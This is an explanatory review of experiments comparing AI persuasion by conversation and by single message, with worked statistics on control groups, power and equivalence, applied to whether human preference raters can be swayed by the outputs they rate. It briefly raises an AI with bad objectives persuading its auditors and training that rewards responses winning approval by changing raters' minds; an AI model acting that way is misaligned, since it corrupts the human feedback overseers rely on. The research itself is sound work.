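# AI persuasion by conversation and by single message, and what each predicts about a person who reads and rates one output

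## The two kinds of persuasion experiment and the rating task

AI persuasion means using text from an artificial intelligence system to change what a person thinks or does. The systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text in reply to text. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) count something as persuasion only if it is intended to move people's attitudes, beliefs or behavior in a particular direction. In an experiment, the intention is clear because a researcher picks a position and instructs the model to argue for it.

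Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion more narrowly, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and calls it manipulation when the method is deceit. The experiments don't always fit clearly into one category. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to check about 467,000 factual claims that AI systems made while trying to persuade people. The model rated about a fifth of them as mostly inaccurate.

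Most of this research grew out of worries about elections, propaganda and fraud. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also worry that an AI system with bad objectives might persuade the people whose job is to audit it.

Persuasion experiments come in two formats. In one, people read a single message, a fixed text they cannot reply to. In the other, they have a conversation of several turns with an AI. The conversation is interactive, meaning that the AI's later text depends on what the person has said. Outside these experiments, developers pay people called raters to judge AI text. Raters record which response is better, or how good one is, and developers train models on these records. Like a participant in a single-message experiment, a rater usually reads a text and moves on, but she reports something different at the end.

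### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose a government is considering a ban on an insecticide that many fruit growers use, and a research team wants to know whether AI-written text can increase support for the ban. (The insecticide, the people and the scores in this example are invented.) The team recruits adults, including Ruth, through an online platform that pays study participants.

Ruth first rates, from 0 to 100, how far she agrees that the government should ban the insecticide, and answers 40. Real studies usually average several questions, because any one wording adds some noise. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, with 76,977 UK adults and 707 political positions, used three questions. Participants also explained their view in their own words before any persuasion began. For one set of issues, the team chose positions with moderate initial support, because somebody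 who starts at 98 has almost no room to move up.

A computer then randomly assigns Ruth either to a group that reads text in favor of the ban or to a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including ones nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to what they gave people to read. According to Noels and colleagues, most studies give each participant only one kind of text, so that reading one kind cannot affect the response to another.

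Afterwards Ruth answers the same questions again, and this time she says 52, which is 12 points higher than before. The text may not have caused all of that change, because people's answers shift even when nobody tries to persuade them. She may have been thinking about pesticides for the first time in years, or have forgotten exactly what she said before. Researchers use the control group to estimate how much answers shift without the text. Say both groups started at an average of 44, and the readers finished at 53 and the control group at 46. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final averages, 7 percentage points toward the advocated position. Because this is an average, everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a lot, and researchers can't tell from it how much of Ruth's own 12 points came from the text.

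The first measurement is useful but not essential. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, asked 25,982 Americans for their opinion only once, at the end. Random groups of that size start out much the same, so the control group's final answers approximate what the readers would have said without the message. Asking beforehand lets researchers adjust for the large differences in where individuals begin, which makes the estimate more precise. But a person who has just answered 40 may be reluctant to contradict herself two minutes later.

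Studies differ in what the control group does, which changes what the measured effect means. In the 2024 study, the control group saw no message. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, gave theirs a neutral text on an irrelevant topic, such as the history of skiing. In the 2026 experiments, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. This last control is the strictest for a study of conversation because it subtracts any effect of spending several minutes with an agreeable chatbot, leaving the effect of the attempt to persuade.

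Bai and colleagues found that messages from models of late 2022 moved readers by about 2 to 4 points. In the 2024 study, a message from a model of average size moved readers by just under 6 points, and the AI conversations of 2026 moved people by about 14. These figures come from different years, models, countries and issues, so comparing them is not enough to tell whether the format caused the difference.

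All of these results describe opinions minutes after exposure. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) retested their participants five to ten months later, the effect in the same people had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decay matters to someone worried about an election, but it is much less reassuring about a rater, who records her judgment while the text is still on the screen.

### What the participant does in each format

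In the single-message format, Ruth reads a page. The standard length is around 200 words, and researchers get it by telling the model to write a persuasive argument of that length for the position. Her message covers falling bee numbers, then residues in streams near orchards, and finally growers abroad who have managed without the chemical. She reads it in about a minute. If she wonders what the ban would do to the price of apples and the text doesn't mention prices, she has to answer the question herself or leave it unanswered. Another participant with quite different doubts may get exactly the same message.

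In the conversation format, Ruth also writes messages. The researchers have told the AI in advance which position to argue for and often what strategy to use, such as giving plenty of facts and evidence. Ruth types that her brother grows pears and cannot afford to lose a crop. The AI responds about the pears, giving figures on alternative treatments and suggesting that the government could phase in the ban. She writes that she is not convinced about the cost, and the AI's next reply is about that. One message from her and one reply make a turn.

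Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) required at least two turns and allowed up to ten. Participants could stop after the second turn and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. In the 2026 experiments, the median was six turns and 14 minutes. The AI's replies in those experiments averaged 294 words, so a typical participant received about 1,800 words of argument, nearly nine times what the reader of a single message gets. If Ruth talks with the AI instead of reading a single message, it therefore both answers her and gives her far more to read.

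### How preference labeling works

Suppose Ruth now works as a rater instead. An AI developer wants its model to answer people well, but nobody has managed to write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones across every subject. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they cannot state the rule, and preference labeling collects these judgments from raters like Ruth.

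The work starts from a prompt, the text that a user types to the model, which in this case asks whether the government should ban the insecticide. The model generates two responses. Response A is the 200-word message from the experiment, word for word. Response B gives considerations for and against a ban and makes no recommendation. Ruth's guidelines tell her to prefer helpful and accurate answers. She reads both responses, chooses A, and goes on to the next item, which may be about tax law or a recipe. (In other versions of the task she scores a single response, say from 1 to 7, and in some she chats with the model before judging it.) No one asks her what she thinks about the insecticide before or after the task, so the data will look the same whether her opinion moved by 12 points or not at all.

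Ruth's choice joins tens of thousands of others, and the developer uses them to train a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and a response and produces a number, a prediction of how well people would like that response. Raters who compare pairs never supply such a number themselves, so the training has to recover it from their choices. The usual way is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives the two responses. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is then

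P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Ruth's label raises A's score relative to B's. Because the reward model has to score texts that no rater has seen, her label also raises, very slightly, the scores of other texts that resemble A. The data don't include Ruth's reason for preferring A. She may have found it clearer or better informed, or she may have come to agree with it.

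The best-known way to use these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the original model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the original model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. A simpler method leaves the model unchanged, generates several responses to each prompt, and shows the user the one that scores highest. Other methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. All of these methods use the raters' choices as the target, so their outputs resemble what raters preferred.

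Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a reward model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a person's belief would shift. At each turn of a new conversation, another model produced 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment), and the participant received the one with the highest predicted shift. The researchers were trying to persuade people and measured whether they did. A developer who collects preference labels is trying to win approval, and the labels don't show how much of that approval, if any, comes from persuasion.

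### The question

Ruth does nearly the same thing when she rates a response as when she reads a single message. In both cases she reads one side's case in a fixed text and can't reply to it, although as a rater she also reads response B. In a conversation she could reply. So what the conversation experiments predict about her as a rater depends largely on whether the back-and-forth is what persuades.

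If persuasion depends on the back-and-forth of conversation, Ruth's view shifted because the AI addressed her brother's pears and then her doubts about cost, and a text that could not do this would have left her view roughly unchanged. A rater who reads one response is then largely protected, whatever the experiments show about conversations. But if reading is enough to persuade, and conversation only adds to the effect, the rater is exposed. She may choose A partly because it has just persuaded her to support the ban, so a response that favors the ban now seems more accurate to her. The truth could also lie anywhere in between, with a single text having half the effect of a conversation, or nine tenths of it.

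Even a clear answer would not settle everything about ratings, because an opinion about a policy differs from an opinion about a text. Noels and colleagues class perceived message quality as a proxy, which can suggest that a text persuades but does not prove that anyone's view changed. Bai and colleagues likewise point out that people are often persuaded by the messages they like, but that making a message more likable does not necessarily make it more persuasive. The rating task depends on the reverse link, from a changed mind to a higher rating, which needs its own evidence.

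Developers who train on human approval rely on it to track how good a response is. If a response can win approval by changing the rater's mind about the matter she is judging, training will tend to favor such responses, and developers won't be able to tell from the labels that this is happening.

Experiments that tested both formats have produced conflicting results. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found AI conversation clearly more persuasive than a 200-word message, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that interaction was more persuasive than one generic text.

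## How to compare a conversation with a single message

Two careful experiments on conversations and single messages can reach opposite conclusions because they used different control groups or different opinion scales. One experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference, or its conversations may have contained much less argument than the other's. Anyone who compares the formats, in a new experiment or a published one, has to check each of these.

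In an extended version of the insecticide example, members of a third group argue with the AI. All three groups start with an average of 44. At the end, the control group averages 46, the readers 53 and the conversation group 56.

### Choose the control group

The persuasive effect of either format is, as before, the gap between two final averages:

persuasive effect = average final opinion in that format's group − average final opinion in the control group

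The message still has an effect of 7 points, and the conversation has one of 56 − 46 = 10 points.

The control group's 2-point rise could come from forgetting, second thoughts, or simply being in a study. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014) note in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption* that people in the control groups of alcohol trials often cut down on drinking, possibly because researchers asked them how much they drank.

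Some of the change may be purely statistical. An answer on a given day is a person's settled opinion plus some random error. Suppose a team wants to talk people out of a belief and recruits only those who rate it 80 or higher. Some of the recruits have a settled opinion of 72 and happened to answer 82 that day. When they answer again they will probably land nearer 72, and the group's average falls without any persuasion. This is regression to the mean. If the average and spread of answers in the whole population stay the same between two surveys, the expected second answer is

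expected second answer = population average + r × (first answer − population average)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of answers. With a population average of 50 and r = 0.9, people who first answer 90 will average 86 the second time. A team with no control group would count those 4 points as persuasion. According to *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Francis Galton first described the pattern over a century ago, when he noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

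Regression to the mean is most likely to be mistaken for persuasion in experiments on strongly held beliefs, because they select people with extreme answers. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and included only people who rated their theory at 50 or more out of 100. The control group talked with an AI about something else, and its average belief fell by only 1.4 points, so regression to the mean explains little of the much larger fall in the other groups.

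Ordinary drift also distorts the comparison between formats. If it runs in the direction of persuasion, it adds the same amount to both and makes them look more alike. In the example, the raw rises from 44 are 9 points for the message and 12 for the conversation, which would suggest that the message has 75% of the conversation's effect. Subtracting the 2 points of drift leaves 7 and 10, so the message has 70% of the conversation's effect.

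Whether the control group does nothing or has a neutral chat matters most when the opinions concern AI, because merely talking with a chatbot could change those opinions. Six of the twelve policy topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) were about how chatbots interact with people, so its control group chatted about travel. Costello and colleagues split their control group among three topics (firefighters, the medical system, and cats versus dogs) in case one of them had an effect of its own.

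A team that uses a different control for each format can change the result without noticing. Suppose that people who chat about travel end at 47, one point above people who do nothing. Measured against the group that did nothing, the message has an effect of 7 points and the conversation 10, so the message has 70% of the conversation's effect. Measured against the travel chat, the effects are 6 and 9, or 67%. But if the team measures the message against the group that did nothing and the conversation against the travel chat, the effects are 7 and 9, or 78%. Using the same control group for both formats avoids this. A human-written message cannot serve as that control, because it changes opinions too.

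### Put the effects on one scale

Researchers measure opinions on scales of 0 to 100, on five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or with yes-or-no questions. A five-point scale has four steps, so each step is worth 25 points out of 100. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots moved people by 0.363 steps on an average of three questions about immigration policy, or about 9 points. The share of people who supported one of those policies at all rose by about 13 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but if a reader compares the 13 with another study's 9, part of the difference comes from how opinions were counted.

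Counting supporters also ignores how far people move. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 is added to the count, but someone who goes from 20 to 45 isn't. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with campaign videos. The two did equally well by the share of supporters, but the videos were ahead by 0.059 steps on the five-point scale, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which was more than chance would easily explain.

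Other researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. The result depends on which standard deviation they use. In one of Costello and colleagues' conversation groups, belief fell by 10.9 points. The standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation, because the study had admitted only people whose belief was in the upper half of the scale, and 24.6 afterwards. Dividing by the first gives 0.70 and by the second 0.44. The study used the average of the two, which gives 0.54. Effects are easier to compare in points on the original scale.

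### Compute the difference and the ratio

Two numbers summarize the comparison:

difference = effect of the conversation − effect of the message

static-to-conversation ratio = effect of the message ÷ effect of the conversation

In the example, the difference is 3 points and the ratio is 0.70. The control group's average cancels out of the difference, since (56 − 46) − (53 − 46) = 56 − 53. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore left the control group out when they compared the two formats in 2025. The ratio needs the control group, and it is meaningless when the conversation has almost no effect.

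If a paper reports that a conversation is 41% more persuasive than a message, the ratio of the message's effect to the conversation's is 1/1.41, or about 0.71. Subtracting 41% from 100% gives the wrong ratio, 0.59, because the 41% is a share of the message's effect, not the conversation's.

Another mistake is to test each format against the control group and compare whether the results are statistically significant. If the conversation beats the control group by a significant margin and the message narrowly fails to, the two may still be almost equally persuasive. Only a direct test of one format against the other can show whether they differ.

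### Check the power

The averages of two random groups differ a little even when the groups read the same thing. The standard error is the typical size of this chance difference. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s, it is

standard error = s × √(2/n)

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no true difference. The estimate varies around the true difference, so the true difference has to be larger than that, about 2.8 standard errors, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of a significant result. That chance is the statistical power. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

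people per group ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (difference squared)

where the variance is the standard deviation squared. Assume a standard deviation of 20 points, so that the variance is 400. To detect a difference of 3 points, a team needs 16 × 400 ÷ 9, or about 700 people per group. To detect 1.5 points it needs 16 × 400 ÷ 2.25, or about 2,800. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

The same formula shows why studies can establish that both formats work without establishing which works better. Detecting the message's effect of 7 points takes only about 130 people per group, but detecting the conversation's 3-point advantage takes more than five times as many. Costello and colleagues had 336 people in the conversation group and 364 in the message group, and calculated that they had 80% power only for differences of about 4.6 points or more.

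With 350 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment has about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Only observed differences of about 3 points or more count as significant, so if the true difference is 1.5 points, any significant result in favor of conversation will be about double the true size or more.

Asking people for their opinions beforehand helps more when those first answers predict the final ones well. If the two correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answers removes about half of the variance in the final ones (0.7² = 0.49), so the study needs about half as many people for the same precision.

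The ratio is harder to estimate precisely than the difference. Even with 700 people in each of the three groups, the 95% interval around the example's ratio of 0.70 would run from about 0.5 to 0.9. Costello and colleagues' estimate of 79% had an interval of 58% to 101%.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose an experiment with 350 people per group puts the conversation 1 point ahead of the single message. The difference is not statistically significant, so the team may report that the formats did not differ. But the 95% interval runs from 2 points in the message's favor to 4 points in the conversation's favor, and 4 points would be a large advantage when the message's whole effect is 7 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say that reading such results as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in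 the scientific literature.

An equivalence test can show that the difference between two formats is too small to matter, though no statistical procedure can show that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a procedure with two one-sided tests. The researchers first decide the smallest difference that would matter, say 1.5 points in either direction. They then test separately whether the data rule out an advantage of that size or larger for the conversation and for the message. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the researchers may call the formats equivalent. They can get the same answer by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside those bounds.

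In the experiment with 350 people per group, the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5 points. The upper end is above the 1.5-point bound, so the team has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 5,000 people per group and a conversation advantage of half a point, the interval would be −0.2 to 1.2, and the formats would be equivalent. An advantage of 0.8 points would be statistically significant, but the formats would still be equivalent because the difference would be too small to matter. An experiment needs about 3,000 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1.5 points, even if the formats are exactly equal.

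Researchers have to use judgment to set the bounds, and they should do so before they see the data. Medicine has some conventions. *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that researchers treat 9 points on a 100-point scale of back pain as the smallest difference that matters, because patients start to say they feel slightly better at that point. For drugs, Tomek and colleagues describe a convention that counts a new version as equivalent if the 90% interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

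A single message can put a rater at risk even if it persuades less than a conversation. If it has 70% of a conversation's effect, a person who reads one output is still exposed to most of the persuasion. To claim that a rater is safe because she can't reply, a researcher would have to show that the ratio of the single message's effect to the conversation's is low, for instance with data that rule out a ratio above 0.2.

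### Check what else differed

The conversation and the message can differ in many ways besides interactivity, and the number of factual claims is probably the most important. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that held across formats, a conversation with ten more claims than the message would be about 3 points more persuasive even if interactivity had no effect. They derived the figure by comparing conversations with one another, so it may not apply exactly to a comparison with a single message, but it is large enough to account for the whole difference in the example.

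Word count is a poor measure of how many claims an AI makes. When Costello and colleagues told their AI to keep its answers short, it used 52% fewer words but made only 32% fewer claims. Conversations also vary widely in length. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 258 words in all, hardly more than a standard single message, while a typical participant in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments received about seven times that. The time people spend differs too, and a team can't match time, words and claims all at once, because a person in a conversation spends part of the time typing.

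The single message may also be weak. If a team uses one text per issue, recruiting more people won't show whether that text is typical of what the model can write. A fair comparison uses the same model for both formats and gives it the same help. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues compared their GPT-4.5 message with only the ordinary GPT-4.5 conversations and left out those in which a reward model had picked the most persuasive replies.

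A single message can also be tailored to the reader or generic. Costello and colleagues' participants first explained in their own words why they believed a conspiracy theory, and the AI then wrote a message for each of them. Comparing a conversation with a generic text therefore measures the combined effect of tailoring and back-and-forth.

People may also quit one format more than the other. In the same experiment, 5.1% of people left during the conversation and 0.8% left the single-message group. If those who quit were the ones the AI had annoyed, counting only the people who stayed makes conversation look more persuasive than it is. A cautious remedy is to assume that the people who left did not change their minds. When Costello and colleagues did this, the single message's effect rose from about 78% to 82% of the conversation's effect.

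The most direct way to deal with these differences is to give both formats the same arguments and facts. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose five arguments for recycling and five for public transit, each with one supporting fact. They used these to generate twenty essays per topic and checked that each essay covered all five arguments and their facts. A chatbot presented the same points in conversation, and participants could end the session only after all five facts had come up.

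Matching the content isolates the effect of the back-and-forth, but it also keeps the AI from choosing new facts in response to what the person says. When Ruth mentions her brother's pears, an unrestricted AI can bring in facts about pears that no essay writer would have thought to include. A matched comparison therefore tests whether an exchange persuades more than the same facts on a page. Testing whether conversations as people actually have them persuade more than messages do requires an unrestricted AI. Because the two designs answer different questions, their results can disagree without either being wrong.

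## Experiments that set an AI conversation against one AI-written message

Three studies from 2025 let some people converse freely with an AI and had others read a single AI-written message. None of them fixed the number of facts in each format, so the conversations and messages were roughly like those people would normally encounter. One study found a large advantage for conversation, and the other two found no advantage.

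### The largest comparison

Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with single messages in two of their three 2025 experiments. In the first, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o and others talked with GPT-4o. In the third, they repeated this comparison with GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a political position and a format.

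Conversation persuaded more than the single message with both models, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5 (both p < 0.001). A p-value that low requires an estimate at least 3.29 standard errors from zero, so the 95% intervals can be no wider than 1.2 to 4.7 points for GPT-4o and 1.5 to 5.7 points for GPT-4.5.

The researchers also give these leads as percentages of the message's effect, 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Dividing the leads by these percentages gives message effects of 7.2 points for GPT-4o (2.94 ÷ 0.41) and 6.9 points for GPT-4.5 (3.60 ÷ 0.52). The version of the paper that *Science* accepted reports 6.1 and 6.9 points. The GPT-4.5 figures agree, but the GPT-4o figures don't, because 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, not 41%. A message effect of 7.1 would fit the 41%, so there may be a misprint, or the researchers may have calculated the two figures in slightly different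 ways.

The discrepancy makes little difference to the ratio of the message's effect to the conversation's. For GPT-4o, the ratio is 1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71 if the percentage is right, and 6.1 ÷ 9.04 = 0.67 if the message effect is right. For GPT-4.5, it is 0.66 either way. So people who read one page changed their views about two thirds as much as people who talked with the AI for an average of nine minutes.

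The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of format. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive in conversation than the August 2024 version. The researchers attribute this to differences in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. If newer models also write more persuasive messages, a message from a newer model could persuade as much as a conversation with an older one.

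Hackenburg and colleagues write in their preprint that their results "conclusively demonstrate" a larger immediate impact for conversation. The results support that claim for the conversations and messages they tested. About 3% of participants dropped out after the computer assigned them to a group, but the main results held when the researchers assumed that those people had not changed their minds. However, the conversations and messages differed in more than interactivity, so the AI's answers to people may not account for the whole 3-point lead.

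The researchers also doubt that many people would keep up such conversations outside a paid survey. Reading a single message takes much less effort, so a campaign might reach more people that way and change more minds in total, even though each reader's views shift less.

### What remained after a month

In the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again one month later. Among those who had talked with GPT-4o and answered the follow-up, 36% of the original effect remained for one of their two conversations and 42% for the other. If the immediate effect was about 9 points, roughly 3 to 4 points were left.

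The researchers report these figures only for conversations. Some theories of persuasion predict that opinions people have argued over last longer than opinions they formed by reading. If so, the message would have lost more of its effect over the month than the conversation did, and the ratio of 0.66 to 0.71 would overstate how well the message does in the long run.

### Six turns with no clear gain

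In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues tested theories including the Elaboration Likelihood Model. According to this model, people who think hard about an argument, for instance by raising questions and objections, change their minds more and for longer than people who take it in passively. A conversation should make people think harder because they have to answer.

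The team ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, using GPT-4. One had 1,862 participants and was about immigration. The other had 1,819 and was about whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. The AI argued against each participant's initial position. People who began neutral were supposed to get a side at random, but a programming error gave all the neutral participants in the immigration study the pro-immigration side. The error affected every format alike, so it should not bias the comparison between them.

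Participants in the four persuasion groups had one of these experiences:

- a generic message, which GPT-4 wrote afresh for each person without knowing anything about them;
- a microtargeted message, which GPT-4 wrote after seeing the person's answers to questions about age, religion, occupation, party and so on;
- a direct conversation of exactly six turns, in which GPT-4 also had this information and argued for the position;
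- a six-turn motivational interview, a technique that therapists use to help people find their own reasons to change.

In a motivational interview about the insecticide, the AI would ask Ruth what worries her about the orchards near her home, repeat her answers back to her, and ask how they fit with her opposition to a ban. It would give her no facts about bees, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to introduce any new arguments in this group.

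One control group had a chat about board games, and the other read a message about them. Their results did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined the two groups. Each of the six groups had a little over 300 people in each experiment.

The generic message, the microtargeted message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The team had expected the effects to increase in that order. On immigration, the motivational interview had no significant effect. The other treatments typically moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked whether participants would vote for a candidate who held the AI's position, and they found no significant differences between formats among people who had started out liberal, conservative or neutral.

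The fairest test of interactivity in this design compares the direct conversation with the microtargeted message, because GPT-4 had the same information about the participant in both. The conversation had no clear advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also found in 2025 that giving the AI personal information adds little, raising the persuasive effect of their conversations by only 0.43 points on average.

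To check whether GPT-4 had used better arguments in one format, Argyle and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, summarize the main argument of every message and conversation in one sentence. They converted the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The summaries from the different formats overlapped heavily, which suggests the formats shared the same core arguments. But a one-sentence summary doesn't capture how many supporting facts a text contained, so the check can't show that the formats were equally informative.

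The poor results of the motivational interview fit another finding by Hackenburg and colleagues. An AI told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before giving any arguments, was significantly less persuasive than one simply told to be as persuasive as it could. In both studies the AI responded closely to what people said but persuaded them less than an AI that just argued, so responsiveness alone is evidently not enough.

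Argyle and colleagues also asked participants how reasonable and worthy of respect they found people who disagreed with them. Only the two kinds of conversation raised these ratings significantly, and only in the schools experiment. The researchers suggest this happened because the AI often argued for tolerance of diversity in those chats, so participants may have been responding to the argument rather than the format.

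### Whether the two studies conflict

Argyle and colleagues conclude that their results count against the theory, at least for short chats, and that the quality of the arguments matters more than getting people to engage with them. They add that people who want to persuade have a much simpler option than conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues say their result contrasts sharply with those of recent smaller studies, citing Argyle and colleagues' study among them. They take their result as support for older theories that conversation is an especially persuasive format.

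The two results may be closer than they seem. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more, and calculated afterwards that they could detect differences above about 1.5 points. They acknowledge that they might have missed a difference of 1 to 1.5 points. With about 310 people per group, the 1.5-point figure requires participants' opinion changes to have a standard deviation of only about 7 points, which is possible when most people's opinions barely change.

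The difference the team should have found depends on whether the advantage of conversation stays the same size when the AI is less persuasive overall. If conversation always added about 3 points, the direct conversation would have been 3 points ahead and both experiments would almost certainly have detected it, so the results rule out a fixed advantage of that size.

The advantage could instead be proportional, so that a conversation always has an effect 41% to 52% larger than a message's. If the messages had effects of 2.5 to 4 points, the conversation would be ahead by 1.0 points (0.41 × 2.5) to 2.1 points (0.52 × 4). The table gives the chance that both experiments would miss an advantage of a given size. It uses both of the researchers' figures for what they could detect, and assumes that those figures are for the conventional 80% power.

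| True advantage of conversation | Chance both miss it, if each has 80% power at 1.5 points | Chance both miss it, if each has 80% power at 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 29% | 51% |
| 1.5 points | 4% | 20% |
| 2 points | 0.1% | 4% |
| 3 points | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Both experiments could easily have missed an advantage of 1 point, but probably not one of 2 points. The studies are therefore compatible if the advantage is proportional to the message's effect and near the lower end of the range. The advantage could also be lower than 41%, because the 95% interval for Hackenburg and colleagues' GPT-4o lead extends down to 1.2 points, which is at most a fifth of the message's effect. An advantage of a fifth would have been less than a point in the American experiments, too small for them to detect reliably.

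Argyle and colleagues argue that any differences they missed "would have to be much smaller than generally expected". This is a valid criticism of the theory they were testing, which predicted a clear gain from conversation, but it doesn't rule out a modest proportional gain.

The reason the AI persuaded people so much less in the American experiments is less clear. Arguing against people's initial positions is unlikely to be the reason, because in an average condition of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. The model is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of changing people's minds about immigration, because Chen and colleagues' chatbots, which ran on a later model, moved Americans by about 9 points on that subject in conversations that were often short. However, the two studies asked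 different questions and recruited different people.

The conversations also differed. Argyle and colleagues required six turns, close to the average of seven in the British experiments, but their sessions lasted a few minutes at most. They say longer conversations might give different results. Short replies would leave the AI less room to add facts that the message lacked, which would make the two formats more alike than they were in Britain.

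The disagreement between these studies matters less for someone who reads one AI response than for theories of persuasion. In the British experiments, reading a message had about two thirds of the conversation's effect, and in the American ones its effect was similar to that of the direct conversation. Neither set of experiments gives any reason to think that people are safe from persuasion because they can't reply.

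### A tie that says little

The third study also found no difference between the formats, but its measure and its size make it much weaker evidence. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) describes an experiment in Hebrew with 200 people on five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food that is high in saturated fat. Half of the participants got arguments from another person and half from an AI, and they knew which. Within each half, 50 people discussed the questions on Telegram, a messaging app, and 50 read one paragraph on each question.

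GPT-4 held the conversations, and a second model rewrote its messages in the participant's own style. A similar prompt produced the paragraphs. Participants who read the AI's paragraphs changed 46 of 250 answers (18.4%), and those who chatted with it changed 48 of 250 (19.2%), a difference of two answers.

The experiment had no group that neither read nor talked, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed anyway. If 15% would have, the paragraphs changed another 3.4% and the conversations another 4.2%, a ratio of about 0.8. If 18% would have, the figures are 0.4% and 1.2%, a ratio of about a third. The data can't show which is closer to the truth. The researchers point out that the confidence intervals for the share of changed answers exclude zero, but the share can't be negative, so random switching alone would put it above zero.

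Havin and Kleinman also counted changes in both directions. They gave the AI a random opinion on each question, so it often agreed with the participant from the start. If Ruth opposed the insecticide ban, read a paragraph that also opposed it, and then decided to support the ban, the study would count her as having changed her opinion, although she moved away from the AI's position. In most groups, people who had disagreed with their partner were more likely to change their answers than those who had agreed. But among people who read the AI's paragraphs, those who had agreed with it did not consistently keep their answers. Some of the 46 changes in that group may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI's arguments, and the true gap between reading and talking may be larger than the measured difference of two answers.

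The researchers support their claim of similarity with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a number that tells how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. By convention, BF₁₀ measures the evidence for a difference against no difference, and BF₀₁ measures the reverse. Havin and Kleinman label their numbers BF₁₀ but interpret them as evidence for no difference. The numbers themselves show which is the mistake:

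| Comparison | Answers changed | Gap | Printed as BF₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading vs. talking, AI partner | 18.4% vs. 19.2% | 0.8 | 13.41 |
| Reading vs. talking, human partner | 21.2% vs. 23.6% | 2.4 | 9.39 |
| AI vs. human, reading | 18.4% vs. 21.2% | 2.8 | 7.69 |
| AI vs. human, talking | 19.2% vs. 23.6% | 4.4 | 3.42 |

The Bayes factors get smaller as the gap widens. They would get larger if they measured evidence for a difference, so they must be mislabeled BF₀₁ values, and the researchers interpreted them correctly.

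Even with the correct label, a Bayes factor of 13.41 is not strong evidence that the formats are equally persuasive. It compares no difference with a range of possible differences that, under the usual default settings, includes many large ones, so a small advantage for conversation could produce the same number. The number may also be too high. In their tests of people's confidence in their opinions, Havin and Kleinman treated the 250 answers in each group as independent, although each person gave five. If they did the same for the Bayes factors, they overstated the evidence. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the AI groups would run from about 6 percentage points in favor of reading to about 8 in favor of talking.

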